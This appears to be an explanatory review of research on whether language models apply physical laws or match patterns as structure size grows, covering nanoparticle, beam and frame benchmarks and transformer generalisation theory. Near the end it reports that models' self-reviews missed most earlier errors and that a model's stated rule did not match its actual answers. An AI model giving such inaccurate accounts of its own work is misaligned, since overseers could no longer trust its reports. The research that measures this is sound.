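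Polat and colleagues deliberately left out the most obvious comparison, a short program that carves the particle from the unit cell and would have zero error at every size. They argue that it would provide no information about learned programs, and they use those programs' errors inside the training range as the reference instead. But the comparison would show something that a ratio of OOD to ID error can't, which is that the input contains everything needed for a perfect answer and the learned programs still make errors at sizes in the training range.

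### Recovering the crystal from the particle

*C2NP* includes the reverse problem, in which a program receives a particle's atoms and has to recover the unit cell's three edge lengths and three angles. It also has to identify the *space group*, the class of symmetries the crystal has. Polat and colleagues report large errors in the cell and near-zero accuracy in getting both the cell and the space group right. No program solved the problem at familiar or unfamiliar sizes.

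The published table gives every program a joint accuracy of 0.50, which is a relative score rather than the share of correct answers. The researchers rescaled each result by its distance from the median of the programs and converted it to a score between 0 and 1. A program at the median always gets 0.50, so five programs that all failed equally would each get that score. Likewise, CDVAE's 1.00 for recovering the cell means only that it did much better than the median program. The table gives no errors in ångströms or degrees, so CDVAE's errors could still have been large.

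These scores are also poor evidence about extrapolation. They barely change between the ID and OOD radii, and Polat and colleagues infer that the programs are generally weak at working out crystal structure. That may well be right, since joint accuracy was already near zero inside the training range and had little room to fall. But if Polat and colleagues rescaled the ID and OOD groups separately, the cell scores would not show a decline shared by all five programs.

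A comparison with a simple rule would help here too. Because carving doesn't move the atoms, the same vectors between atoms of one element recur throughout the particle. A conventional program could search for the shortest vectors that repeat and build the cell from them. If it succeeded at 6 Å, that would show that the smallest particles contain enough information to determine the cell, and that the learned programs fail there for some other reason.

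### Is text input the cause?

In *SCALAR*, Polat and colleagues trained three networks that work directly with atom positions, and they report errors in the predicted number of atoms for two of them. These errors are much larger outside the training range, so receiving a description in words and numbers instead of the geometry itself probably does not fully explain the language models' errors. The researchers conclude that changes of size are hard for both text-based and geometric models.

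Percentage errors exaggerate this rise because the smallest particles dominate them. For example, a version of the constant model could always predict the average number of atoms over the training radii, calculated by assuming the cube law.

| Method | Error in atom count, ID | Error in atom count, OOD |
|---|---|---|
| E(3)NN | 106% | 313% |
| CGCNN | 185% | 464% |
| Always the training average | 124% | 413% |

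The constant answer is off by 886% at 10 Å and by 63% at 30 Å. Its scores fall between those of the two networks in both groups, so the networks may have learned little or nothing about size even inside the training range. The task should be trivial for them, since their input lists every atom and a program could count the entries. One possible cause is that networks of this kind often average over the atoms instead of adding them up, which discards the number of atoms.

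These results show that a program can fail at this task without processing any text. The networks may fail because of a design choice unrelated to the language models' failures, so text could still contribute to those failures.

The graph network in *OraclePhys* is better evidence because it works. It and the trained language model each found the governing story in 110 of the 150 hardened frames. On 1,200 new questions, the language model scored 70.3% and the network 67.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading a description instead of structured data therefore doesn't seem to hurt the language model's performance on frames. The comparison is imperfect, since the two models differ in much more than their input.

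A frame's description is also short and complete. Text could still be a handicap with longer descriptions, such as the crystal files in *AtomWorld*.

### Beams with and without generated code

Engineers usually use tools to solve these problems, and a language model can too. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, asked Llama-3.3 70B for the forces at the supports of 10-metre beams. They moved the load along the beam one metre at a time and repeated each question 500 times. They then had the same model write code for OpenSeesPy, a finite-element library, and ran the code. The table gives the share of correct answers for beams supported at both ends, averaged over load positions.

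| Load | Model alone | Model writing code |
|---|---|---|
| One point load | 87.1% | over 99% |
| One metre of distributed load | 93.6% | over 99% |
| Point load and full-length distributed load | 75.8% | over 99% |
| Point load and one metre of distributed load | 73.1% | over 99% |

Without code, the model did worst when the load was directly over a support or beyond the last one. In the second set of beams, one support is in the middle, so half the beam extends past it. When these beams carried both a point load and a full-length distributed load, accuracy fell below 10% if the point load was on the overhanging half. As in the *BeamPERL* example, a load there pushes the opposite end up, so the support at that end has to hold the beam down.

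The printed answers contain different kinds of mistakes. In one, the model split a load equally between the supports although the load was directly over one of them. In another, it set up the right equations but made an algebra error that a solver would have avoided.

When the model used code, its accuracy stayed above 99% wherever the load was placed. The remaining mistakes came from translating the problem into code. The model sometimes added a support at the free end or made a distributed load one metre too long.

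The two conditions also differed in their prompts. The prompt for writing code contained a complete worked example, instructions for the library's functions and several examples of combined loads. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of removing each part separately on three new beam problems. Without the complete example, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 0% on all three. Without the function examples, it fell to 2.6%, 29.6% and 62.3%. They didn't give the model comparable worked examples for solving the beams in words, so it's unclear how much of the improvement on the original beams came from the solver and how much from the examples.

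Every beam in the main test is 10 metres long, so the study doesn't test size either. It does show that a model can do badly on an unusual arrangement even when the structure is no larger than the ones it handles well.

### Solvers on larger frames

Later work from the same group does vary size. *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses several *agents*, language models that each handle one step of a larger task. One extracts the dimensions from a description, others list the frame's joints and members, and others write the OpenSeesPy code. The result is correct only if every joint, member and load is right.

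The group's earlier system, in which the agents worked one after another, made no errors on frames with three bays. On frames with five bays, its accuracy fell as low as 60%, and at seven bays and seven stories it ran out of time. The new system averaged 99% accuracy on the 20 frames with three or five bays. It was right in 90% and 100% of runs on two frames with seven bays, and in 80% of runs on one with ten.

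With ten runs per frame, 80% means eight correct runs. The ten-bay frame has about 170 members, while a typical five-bay frame has about 35. If each member carried the same small risk of error, a 99% success rate on the smaller frame would fall to about 95% on the larger one. Eight or fewer correct runs out of ten would then happen roughly one time in ten, so the result isn't evidence of anything beyond errors accumulating gradually as the number of members grows.

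The solver does the same calculation at any size, so size now matters mainly because the agents have to write more for a larger structure. In one failed run, which used Llama for every step, the story heights were 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres. The third floor should have been at 12 metres, but the agent put it at 13 and carried the error into the floors above. In another failed run, an agent left out the load on one beam. Automatic checks catch some mistakes, such as duplicate joints or a wrong number of stories, and make the agents try again.

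Geng and colleagues also asked two general models to write the whole script from the description. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 37% of the time and GPT-4o never did. Both models are old by now, so we can infer little about current models from these rates. The results show that access to a solver wasn't enough, and that much of the system's success comes from how the researchers divided the work. They wrote the rules for adding each bay and story themselves, including the formulas for the coordinates. The agents have to apply those rules many times without a mistake.

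*Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) extends this approach with a similar team of agents that writes models for several engineering programs, and *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026) extends it to three-dimensional frames.

### Does a tool answer the question or change it?

Li and colleagues left tools out of their test. They expect that a language model with a solver would probably solve their frames, but they distinguish the knowledge built into the tool from what the model's parameters contain. This distinction hardly matters to an engineer who needs to know which story will drift most, and for that purpose the accuracy of the whole system is the right measure. But a correct answer from a finite-element program gives a researcher almost no evidence about whether the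 model has learned how drift depends on force and stiffness.

How much a tool changes what a test measures depends on what the model still has to supply. In the frame systems, the solver contains the mechanics and the researchers provide the rules for the geometry. A particle problem could require the model to supply the geometric rule itself, if it had to write a program that carves a particle from a CIF and computes its hull without a worked example or a specialised library. An examiner could then read the rule in the code, which isn't possible with a single predicted number, and run the code at sizes far outside any benchmark.

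Code can still fail on larger structures if it contains a fixed number that only suits small ones, such as the 20 copies of the unit cell in *SCALAR*. Testing such a program only at 10 and 20 Å would not reveal the problem. Neither *SCALAR* nor *OraclePhys* reports results for language models with tools. A study could separate errors in arithmetic from errors in the physical rule and errors in describing the structure by giving the same models the same questions with no tools, with a plain programming language and with a full solver.

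## Why performance falls with size, and whether that shows a missing physical law

When a model answers well about small structures and badly about larger ones, it is natural to conclude that it never learned the physics. Polat and colleagues draw a conclusion of this kind in *SCALAR*, and Hage and Buehler do so in *BeamPERL*. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. The model performs worse on sizes outside its training range.
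2. The physical law is the same at every size.
3. A system that applied the law would perform equally well at every size.

The conclusion is that the model does not apply the law but matches patterns from its training examples instead.

If the premises are true, the model does not apply the law. To conclude that it matches patterns instead, we must also assume that a model does only one or the other. It could do some of both, for example by putting a partly memorized value into the right formula.

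### Does performance fall, and does the law stay the same?

Whether performance falls with size depends on the task. In *SCALAR*, most models' relative errors hardly change outside the training range. The ranking-trained copy in *OraclePhys* performs well on frames taller than any it trained on. The clearest declines are in Podstawski's graphs and the long crystal files of *AtomWorld*, where a larger structure also takes much more text to describe.

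The same law holds at every size for carved particles and simplified frames, but a model is more likely to know a textbook formula, which only approximates the true answers. Even a model that applied the sphere formula perfectly would do better on large particles than on small ones, because the convex hull of a large particle fills a larger share of the sphere.

A bigger problem with the third premise is that real systems make mistakes, and several known causes produce more of them on larger problems.

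### Errors that accumulate

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step goes right with probability p, and a single wrong step spoils the answer. The chance of a right answer is

$$P(n) = p^n$$

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time and a 100-step task about 37% of the time. A person who understands addition will also make more mistakes adding 100 numbers than adding 10.

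Taller frames require more steps. A model that ranks the stories by comparing every pair makes 6 comparisons for four stories and 15 for six. If each comparison is right 99% of the time, the model gets the full order right 94% of the time for four stories and 86% for six. Finding only the governing story takes 3 comparisons for four stories and 5 for six, so the success rates are 97% and 95%.

The formula holds only if mistakes are independent and the model never corrects them. The examiner can also use it as a rough test. If accuracy on large structures is about what the error rate on small ones predicts, as it was for the ten-bay frame that Geng and colleagues tested, no further explanation is needed. A much steeper fall would need another cause.

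For some tasks, accumulated errors can't explain a fall in performance. For example, to find the volume of a sphere, a model cubes the radius and multiplies by a constant, which takes the same number of steps at 29 Å as at 27 Å.

### A fixed amount of computation in each pass

Nearly all language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and processes them in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called *attention* brings information to each position from other positions, and a small calculation then updates each position separately. The number of layers stays the same for longer inputs, so one pass can carry out only a limited number of steps that depend on each other.

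A model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning. Each new token requires another pass, and later passes can use the tokens that earlier ones produced. With enough tokens, a transformer can in theory carry out any computation.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, measured how performance changes with the size of the input. Here size means the number of bits, symbols, bracket pairs or network nodes. They ran three experiments:

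- In the first, they trained small transformers separately at each size from 8 to 256 and tested them at the same size.
- In the second, they trained models on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They tried three model sizes and nine ways of representing position, with five runs of each combination.
- In the third, they tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on sizes up to 128 with reasoning turned off. Better models were available by late 2026.

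For most tasks, they adjusted scores so that the best constant answer gets 0% and a perfect model gets 100%. A task counts as solved if at least one model scores 90% or more at the largest size. In the second experiment, the same model must also reach 90% at every smaller test size. The table merges some closely related tasks.

| Task | Small models, trained at the test size | Small models, trained on 8–32 and tested to 256 | Pretrained models, tested to 128 |
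|---|---|---|---|
| Are all bits 1? Is any bit 1? | solved | solved | solved |
| Are at least half the bits 1? | solved | solved | failed |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | failed | failed | failed |
| Report the symbol at a given position | solved | not comparable | failed |
| Combine two or three bits at given positions | failed | not comparable | failed |
| Combine two or three bits at fixed, hidden positions | solved | solved | not tested |
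| Add two binary numbers | failed | failed | failed |
| Follow nested brackets of one kind, limited depth | solved | failed | failed |
| The same, unlimited depth | failed | solved | failed |
| Follow nested brackets of two kinds, limited depth | solved | failed | failed |
| The same, unlimited depth | failed | failed | failed |
| Find what followed a symbol's last appearance | solved | solved | failed |
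| Repeat that search two or three times | failed | failed | failed |
| Is a given link in the network? | failed | failed | solved |
| Are two nodes connected? | failed | failed | failed |

The threshold is lenient for the small models. Only one of the 135 models trained on short inputs handled nested brackets of unlimited depth up to size 256. In the task with hidden positions, those positions were all among the first 20, so longer inputs added only bits that the model could ignore.

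The majority question (are at least half the bits 1?) is the most informative for the argument about physical laws. Small transformers learned it from strings of up to 32 bits and still answered well at 256, so one pass through a transformer is enough for the task. The prompt gave the five pretrained models the full rule, so they didn't need to discover or remember it. They had some success on short strings, but none solved the task at 128 bits.

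Altabaa and colleagues then gave GPT-5 the same tasks with reasoning turned on, and it solved most of them up to size 128, including the majority question. The rule was in the prompt both times, so the earlier failure can't have come from a missing rule. That failure is a counterexample to the claim that a system with the right rule performs equally well at every size.

The exceptions were nested brackets, binary addition and one version of combining bits at given positions. In the bracket task, the model has to list every symbol that could legally follow each bracket, and the researchers think this answer format caused the failures. In binary addition, some answers reached the length limit, but excluding them does not change the grades.

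Only GPT-5 was tested with reasoning. These rules are also simple definitions, whereas a question about a particle usually requires the model to recall the law for itself.

### Why no single theory explains the results

Altabaa and colleagues compared the results with seven mathematical theories of what transformers can do. Each theory simplifies attention differently. Some assume that attention picks out one position at a time, so they wrongly predict that transformers can't answer the majority question. C-RASP, a small programming language for describing transformers, treats attention as an average over everything so far. It correctly predicts that transformers can count, but wrongly predicts that they can't find what followed a symbol's last appearance. Other theories allow so much computation that they predict success on many tasks transformers fail to learn.

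Of the seven theories, C-RASP fits best. It correctly predicted the outcome of 13 of the 16 tasks in the experiment with longer inputs, where always predicting failure would have been right on 10. For pretrained models without reasoning, C-RASP was right on 12 of 17 tasks, and none of the seven theories did as well as always predicting failure, which would have been right on 15.

Six of the theories describe what a transformer could compute with ideal parameters, not what training will find. This matters for at least two of the failures. When asked whether the number of 1s in an eight-bit string is odd, small transformers scored 50% to 59% on their own training examples. There are only 256 such strings, so size can't explain the failure. Small transformers also failed to learn whether a link is in a network when the training data labelled only the final answer. They could learn the task when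 the researchers put the question first and labelled every link as a match or not, so the architecture could already represent the solution. One model trained this way on networks of up to 32 nodes also worked on networks of 256.

### Positions and distances outside the training range

Attention on its own ignores word order. Most transformers therefore have a *position encoding*, which marks where each token is or how far apart two tokens are. If all the training examples are short, the model isn't trained on later positions or longer distances.

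Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, separated unfamiliar distances from unfamiliar positions. They kept the input at 256 tokens and trained models to copy ten tokens after a delay. Training delays ranged from 15 to 25 tokens, and the test also included other delays. The models predicted each token from the correct preceding tokens, so errors couldn't accumulate.

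Accuracy was high at the trained delays and fell outside them, although the rule for copying is the same at every delay. Models with RoPE, the positional encoding used in many large language models, did worst, and models with no explicit positional encoding did best. Training on a wider range of delays improved accuracy beyond that range, but the improvement was less than proportional to the added width.

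Altabaa and colleagues also found that success on longer inputs depends heavily on the encoding, and that no encoding worked for every task. The one model that handled brackets of unlimited depth had no explicit encoding.

These effects could matter for frames, whose descriptions get longer with height, but not for the particles in *SCALAR*, where only one number in the prompt changes.

The claim that a system applying the law would do equally well at every size is therefore most plausible for questions like those in *SCALAR*, where a larger particle adds few steps. But on these questions, most models' relative error hardly changes with size. Performance falls most clearly on tasks where even a system that knew the rule would be expected to make more mistakes as size increases.

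### Shortcuts that fit only the training sizes

Training favours any method that gives right answers on the training examples, including one that works only on them. In *BeamPERL*, for instance, one formula fits every training beam but is wrong for most beams with moved supports. Of the causes considered here, only this one supports the original conclusion, because a model that relies on such a shortcut isn't applying the law.

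However, a shortcut doesn't always cause a visible fall in performance. Suppose a model has learned the parabola that best fits the volumes of spheres with radii from 12 to 28 Å. The parabola has no cubic term, so the model's growth law is wrong.

| Radius (Å) | 10 | 13 | 20 | 28 | 30 | 60 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the parabola | +57% | +2% | 0% | −1% | −2% | −29% | −81% |

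The parabola is only 2% too low at 30 Å, so a test that stopped there would suggest that the model had learned the law. The error is obvious at 10 Å, but an average of absolute errors over both ends would mostly hide it. Neither a fall in performance nor good performance just above the training range is enough to establish whether the model has learned the law.

### How long the training examples need to be

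*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) examines how large a model's training cases must be to guarantee that it makes no errors on larger ones. It considers an ideal learner, which sees every possible example up to some length and fits them all perfectly.

No general method can calculate a sufficient training length for a C-RASP program from the program's size, even for programs that correspond to two-layer transformers. The proof relies on a known result that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. For any such equation, one can write a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string if a solution exists and none otherwise. A method for calculating a sufficient training length would therefore decide which equations have solutions, which is impossible.

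The result also holds for transformers whose attention becomes more precise as the input gets longer. For transformers that use fixed-precision numbers, as real computers do, a sufficient length does exist, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the program.

These are worst cases over all possible rules, and simple rules may need only short examples. Still, success in one range of sizes can't guarantee success at every size without some assumption about which rules the model might have learned. An ordinary learner, with limited data and imperfect training, has no better guarantee.

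In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) ask whether it is better to add more training examples or longer ones. One of their tasks is to detect whether a string contains all 15 letters of an alphabet. A model trained only on strings of 14 letters or fewer never sees a positive example, however many strings it trains on.

Let N be the number of training strings, K their maximum length and s the number of symbols. Let C be a length that is certain to be enough to reveal any difference between the learned rule and the true one. With high probability, the error rate on longer strings is at most

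$$\epsilon \le \frac{\rho B}{N\,a(K)}, \qquad a(K) = \Pr\big(\text{at least } C \text{ successes in } K \text{ tries}\big)$$

Here each try succeeds with probability 1/s, ρ is s/(s−1), and B depends mainly on the sizes of the model and the rule it is learning. If K is below C, a(K) is zero and there is no guarantee.

For example, with two symbols and C = 10, a(K) is 1/1,024 at K = 10 and 0.59 at K = 20. Doubling the string length from 10 to 20 therefore reduces the number of strings needed for the same guarantee about 600-fold. Once most strings are long enough to be informative, making them longer helps little.

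Henry and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of task and tested them on strings five times as long as the training strings. When the training strings were longer, the models often needed far fewer of them. The theory assumes fixed precision, no position encoding and an idealised way of choosing parameters, and its constants are too large to give realistic numbers for an actual model.

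An older experiment that Yang and colleagues cite is consistent with this. Language models trained on sums of 15-digit numbers couldn't add 20-digit numbers, however large the models were. Models trained on 30-digit numbers generalised to 60 digits, and beyond a certain point more training examples made little difference.

The obvious experiment for frames is to keep the amount of training text the same but use fewer frames, include some with five stories, and test on frames with six or more. In *OraclePhys*, the last doubling of the number of ordinary small frames barely improved results on the hardened test, so adding taller frames may help more than adding more small ones.

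### A decline without a known cause

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, investigated why performance falls as the number of columns in a table increases. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 labeled rows of numbers and asked it to label new rows without tools. To vary the number of columns without changing the kind of problem, they replaced the original columns with random mixtures of them.

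The language model's accuracy fell as columns were added, while the other eight methods, all conventional programs, stayed level or improved. With about 16 columns or more, it did no better on most datasets than always choosing the most common label. Its accuracy also fell when the researchers spread two-column data across as many as 64 columns, although the extra columns added no information.

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested four other explanations and rejected them all:

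- **Overlapping groups.** Moving the labelled groups apart helped the language model less than any other method, and it still did poorly when they were fully separate.
- **The text format.** When one of up to 60 columns contained the answer, the model found and copied it nearly every time.
- **Long numbers.** Rounding to fewer decimal places made no difference.
- **Too many answers at once.** Asking for half or a quarter as many labels per question didn't help.

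With two columns, the model's answers closely resembled those of methods that compare each new point with nearby examples. With more columns, the closest of 252 conventional programs matched the model's answers only about 65% of the time, and mixing in a growing share of guesses made little difference. The researchers conclude that the mechanism remains unknown.

Performance may fall because each answer requires more calculation, a possibility the tests don't exclude. One dataset has 60 columns and about 166 training rows, so comparing one new row with all of them takes nearly 10,000 subtractions, against 332 with two columns. Asking for fewer labels reduces the total work but not the work for each label. This explanation is only a guess, and the evidence comes from a single model, apart from a check of another model on two-column data.

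The cause of a decline can remain unknown even when the decline is well documented and the obvious explanations have been carefully tested. In this case, the model also had to work out the rule from examples, so the results don't show whether it failed to find the rule or failed to apply it. Researchers have ruled out far fewer explanations in tests of physical size, so a missing physical law is only one of several possible explanations there.

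### Right direction, wrong amount

A model can also know part of a law. Dong Zhang (2026; not the first author of *ABench-Physics*) studied this in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, using invented physics that models can't simply remember. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read everyday descriptions of an unfamiliar world, then had to work out its rules, restate them precisely, predict new events and review their own work. Each step used a new session, and each model completed the whole process five times per world.

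In Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system loses 1% of its value per second, including the swing of a spring and the temperature of a cup. A spring's swing of 10 cm shrinks to 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. The models made 60 numerical predictions about this world. All 60 had the right direction of change, but 23 had the wrong amount.

Most of these mistakes came from reverting to ordinary physics. Typically, a model calculated the measured quantity as if energy decayed by 1% per second. The spring would still slow down, but because its energy is proportional to the square of its swing, the calculated swing after 100 seconds would be 6.1 cm instead of 3.7 cm.

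The models got every direction right in Decay World, but everything there shrinks, so a model that always answered "less" would presumably have done as well. In another world, where force produces speed instead of acceleration, all 45 numerical predictions had the right direction and amount. Models got the amount wrong only where one rule had to cover several kinds of phenomena. Each model had only five trials, which is too few to give reliable rates.

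The results for the separate steps show that stating a law correctly doesn't guarantee applying it correctly, or vice versa. In three Decay World trials, the model found the rule and restated it correctly but got at least one prediction wrong. In another trial, it failed to state the rules correctly but got every prediction right.

No Decay World trial passed every step, although 62% of the numerical predictions were correct. Each trial had to get four predictions right, which at that rate would happen only about one time in seven even if the rest of the trial were perfect. The models were also poor at catching their mistakes. Across all three worlds, their reviews reported no error in 22 of the 30 trials in which an earlier step had failed. If the same is true of physical calculations, self-correction won't do much to stop errors from accumulating.

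A model may also have learned only part of the law relating a nanoparticle's radius to its number of atoms. Suppose a prompt gives 65 atoms for a particle with a radius of 10 Å, and the model has to predict the number for a radius of 30 Å. A model that has learned only that larger particles have more atoms will give some larger number. One that scales the count with the radius will give 195, one that scales it with the surface area will give 585, and one that uses the correct cube law will give about 1,755. Since all of these answers go in the right direction, a score based on order, like the trend scores in *SCALAR*, can't reliably distinguish the last two.

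Testing whether a model has learned a physical law involves several questions. The model may have learned the direction of the effect but not the exponent, or the exponent but not which volume the examiner means. It may also have learned the whole law but default to a more familiar one.

### How to tell a missing law from faulty execution

An examiner can give the model one kind of help at a time and see what changes. The table shows what to expect if the model has only one problem.

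| Change to the test | If the law is missing | If execution is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Put the formula in the prompt | Accuracy recovers | Accuracy stays low |
| Provide a calculator | Errors remain | Arithmetic errors disappear |
| Allow more reasoning | Little change, unless the model can derive the law | Accuracy often recovers |
| Ask only for the direction of change | Answers may still be right | Answers are usually right |

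GPT-5's results on the majority question fit the right-hand column, because it failed even when the prompt included the rule and succeeded once it could reason. Asking only for the direction of change is the weakest test, since right answers fit both columns. It is useful mainly when the answers are wrong, because a calculator won't help a model that predicts fewer atoms in a larger particle.

A formula in the prompt, like a solved example, can also help just by showing which volume the examiner means, so the examiner should define that volume in every version of the question. The calculator should only do arithmetic, because a finite-element program would also supply the mechanics.

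If a model lacks the law and also calculates badly, giving it only the formula or only a calculator may not be enough. It might answer 20% of questions correctly without help, 25% with the formula, 25% with the calculator and 95% with both. Only a test that includes all four conditions would show this pattern.

Another useful test rescales all the lengths, which changes the numbers but not the geometry. The number of atoms in a carved particle depends on the ratio of its radius to the edge of the unit cell. A 60 Å particle of a crystal with 8 Å cells therefore has as many atoms as a 30 Å particle of the same crystal shrunk to 4 Å cells. If a model fails only on the 60 Å version, the cause is the unfamiliar numbers, since the law and the atom count are the same in both versions.

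Asking the model to state its rule is less reliable. Garnelo and Czarnecki asked Claude to explain its labels on 20 two-column tasks. In four of them, the labels largely fitted the data but the stated rule didn't. It is better to estimate the rule from the answers themselves. For predicted volumes at two radii, the implied exponent is

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\log(\hat V_2/\hat V_1)}{\log(R_2/R_1)}$$

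A model that applies the cube law but makes random calculation errors will give exponents scattered around 3, while one with the wrong law will consistently give a different value. The parabola described earlier, for example, implies an exponent of 2.8 between 28 and 30 Å, but only 2.2 between 60 and 300 Å.

The estimated exponent is only useful if the sizes are far apart. Between 28 and 30 Å, a 5% error in one volume shifts it by 0.7, enough to make a cube law look almost like a square law. The same error shifts it by 0.02 between 28 and 280 Å.
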